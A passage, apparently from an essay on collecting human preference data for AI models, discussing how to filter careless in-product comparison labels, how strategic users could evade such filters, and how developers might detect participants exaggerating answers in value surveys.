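Feedback that users give inside a product is even harder to check. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users are good judges of answers to their own questions, but they don't have to choose carefully. The company can't check their choices by planting test questions with known answers, because the users write the prompts.

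Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from two models, one known to be stronger. If a share $p$ of people would prefer the stronger model's answer to a prompt, they assume that a user picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) ,$$

where $\eta$ measures how attentive the user is. It is 1 for a careful user and 0 for one who clicks at random. If $p$ is 70% on average, careful users will pick the stronger model 70% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. The developer can estimate each user's $\eta$ from their record and discard the labels of those who score low. In Cai and Li's tests, this filtering improved the models trained on the remaining labels.

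The method targets carelessness, and a strategic user could pass it easily. Suppose a user answers honestly except on one political topic, which makes up a tenth of their comparisons, and always picks the answer they like less on that topic. They would choose the stronger model about 66% of the time, which gives them an estimated $\eta$ of 0.8. An honest user who dislikes the stronger model's style would look careless, and the filter might discard their labels.

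### What developers do now

Baum wrote in 2024 that few AI systems were governed by society's combined values, and that those few existed mainly for research. He saw little need yet to guard them against manipulation, but recommended watching the technology and preparing safeguards for when they would be needed.

In OpenAI's 2025 survey on model behaviour, the company chose which changes to adopt, so participants' rankings didn't automatically decide anything. To manipulate the outcome, a participant would have had to guess what OpenAI's staff would find persuasive, which is harder than exploiting a known formula. But the company also controlled who took part, what they were asked and what happened to their answers, so participants had to trust it on every point that Baum raises.

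A developer could test for misreporting by randomly splitting participants into two groups. It would tell one group that it will average their answers, and the other that it will adopt the answers of one person drawn at random. Random assignment makes the two groups' true preferences similar on average, so if the first group's answers were consistently more extreme, the most likely explanation would be that people exaggerated to move the average. The developer would also have to ask participants to explain the rule back, because Li's results suggest that many people in the second group might not realise that honesty was their best choice.
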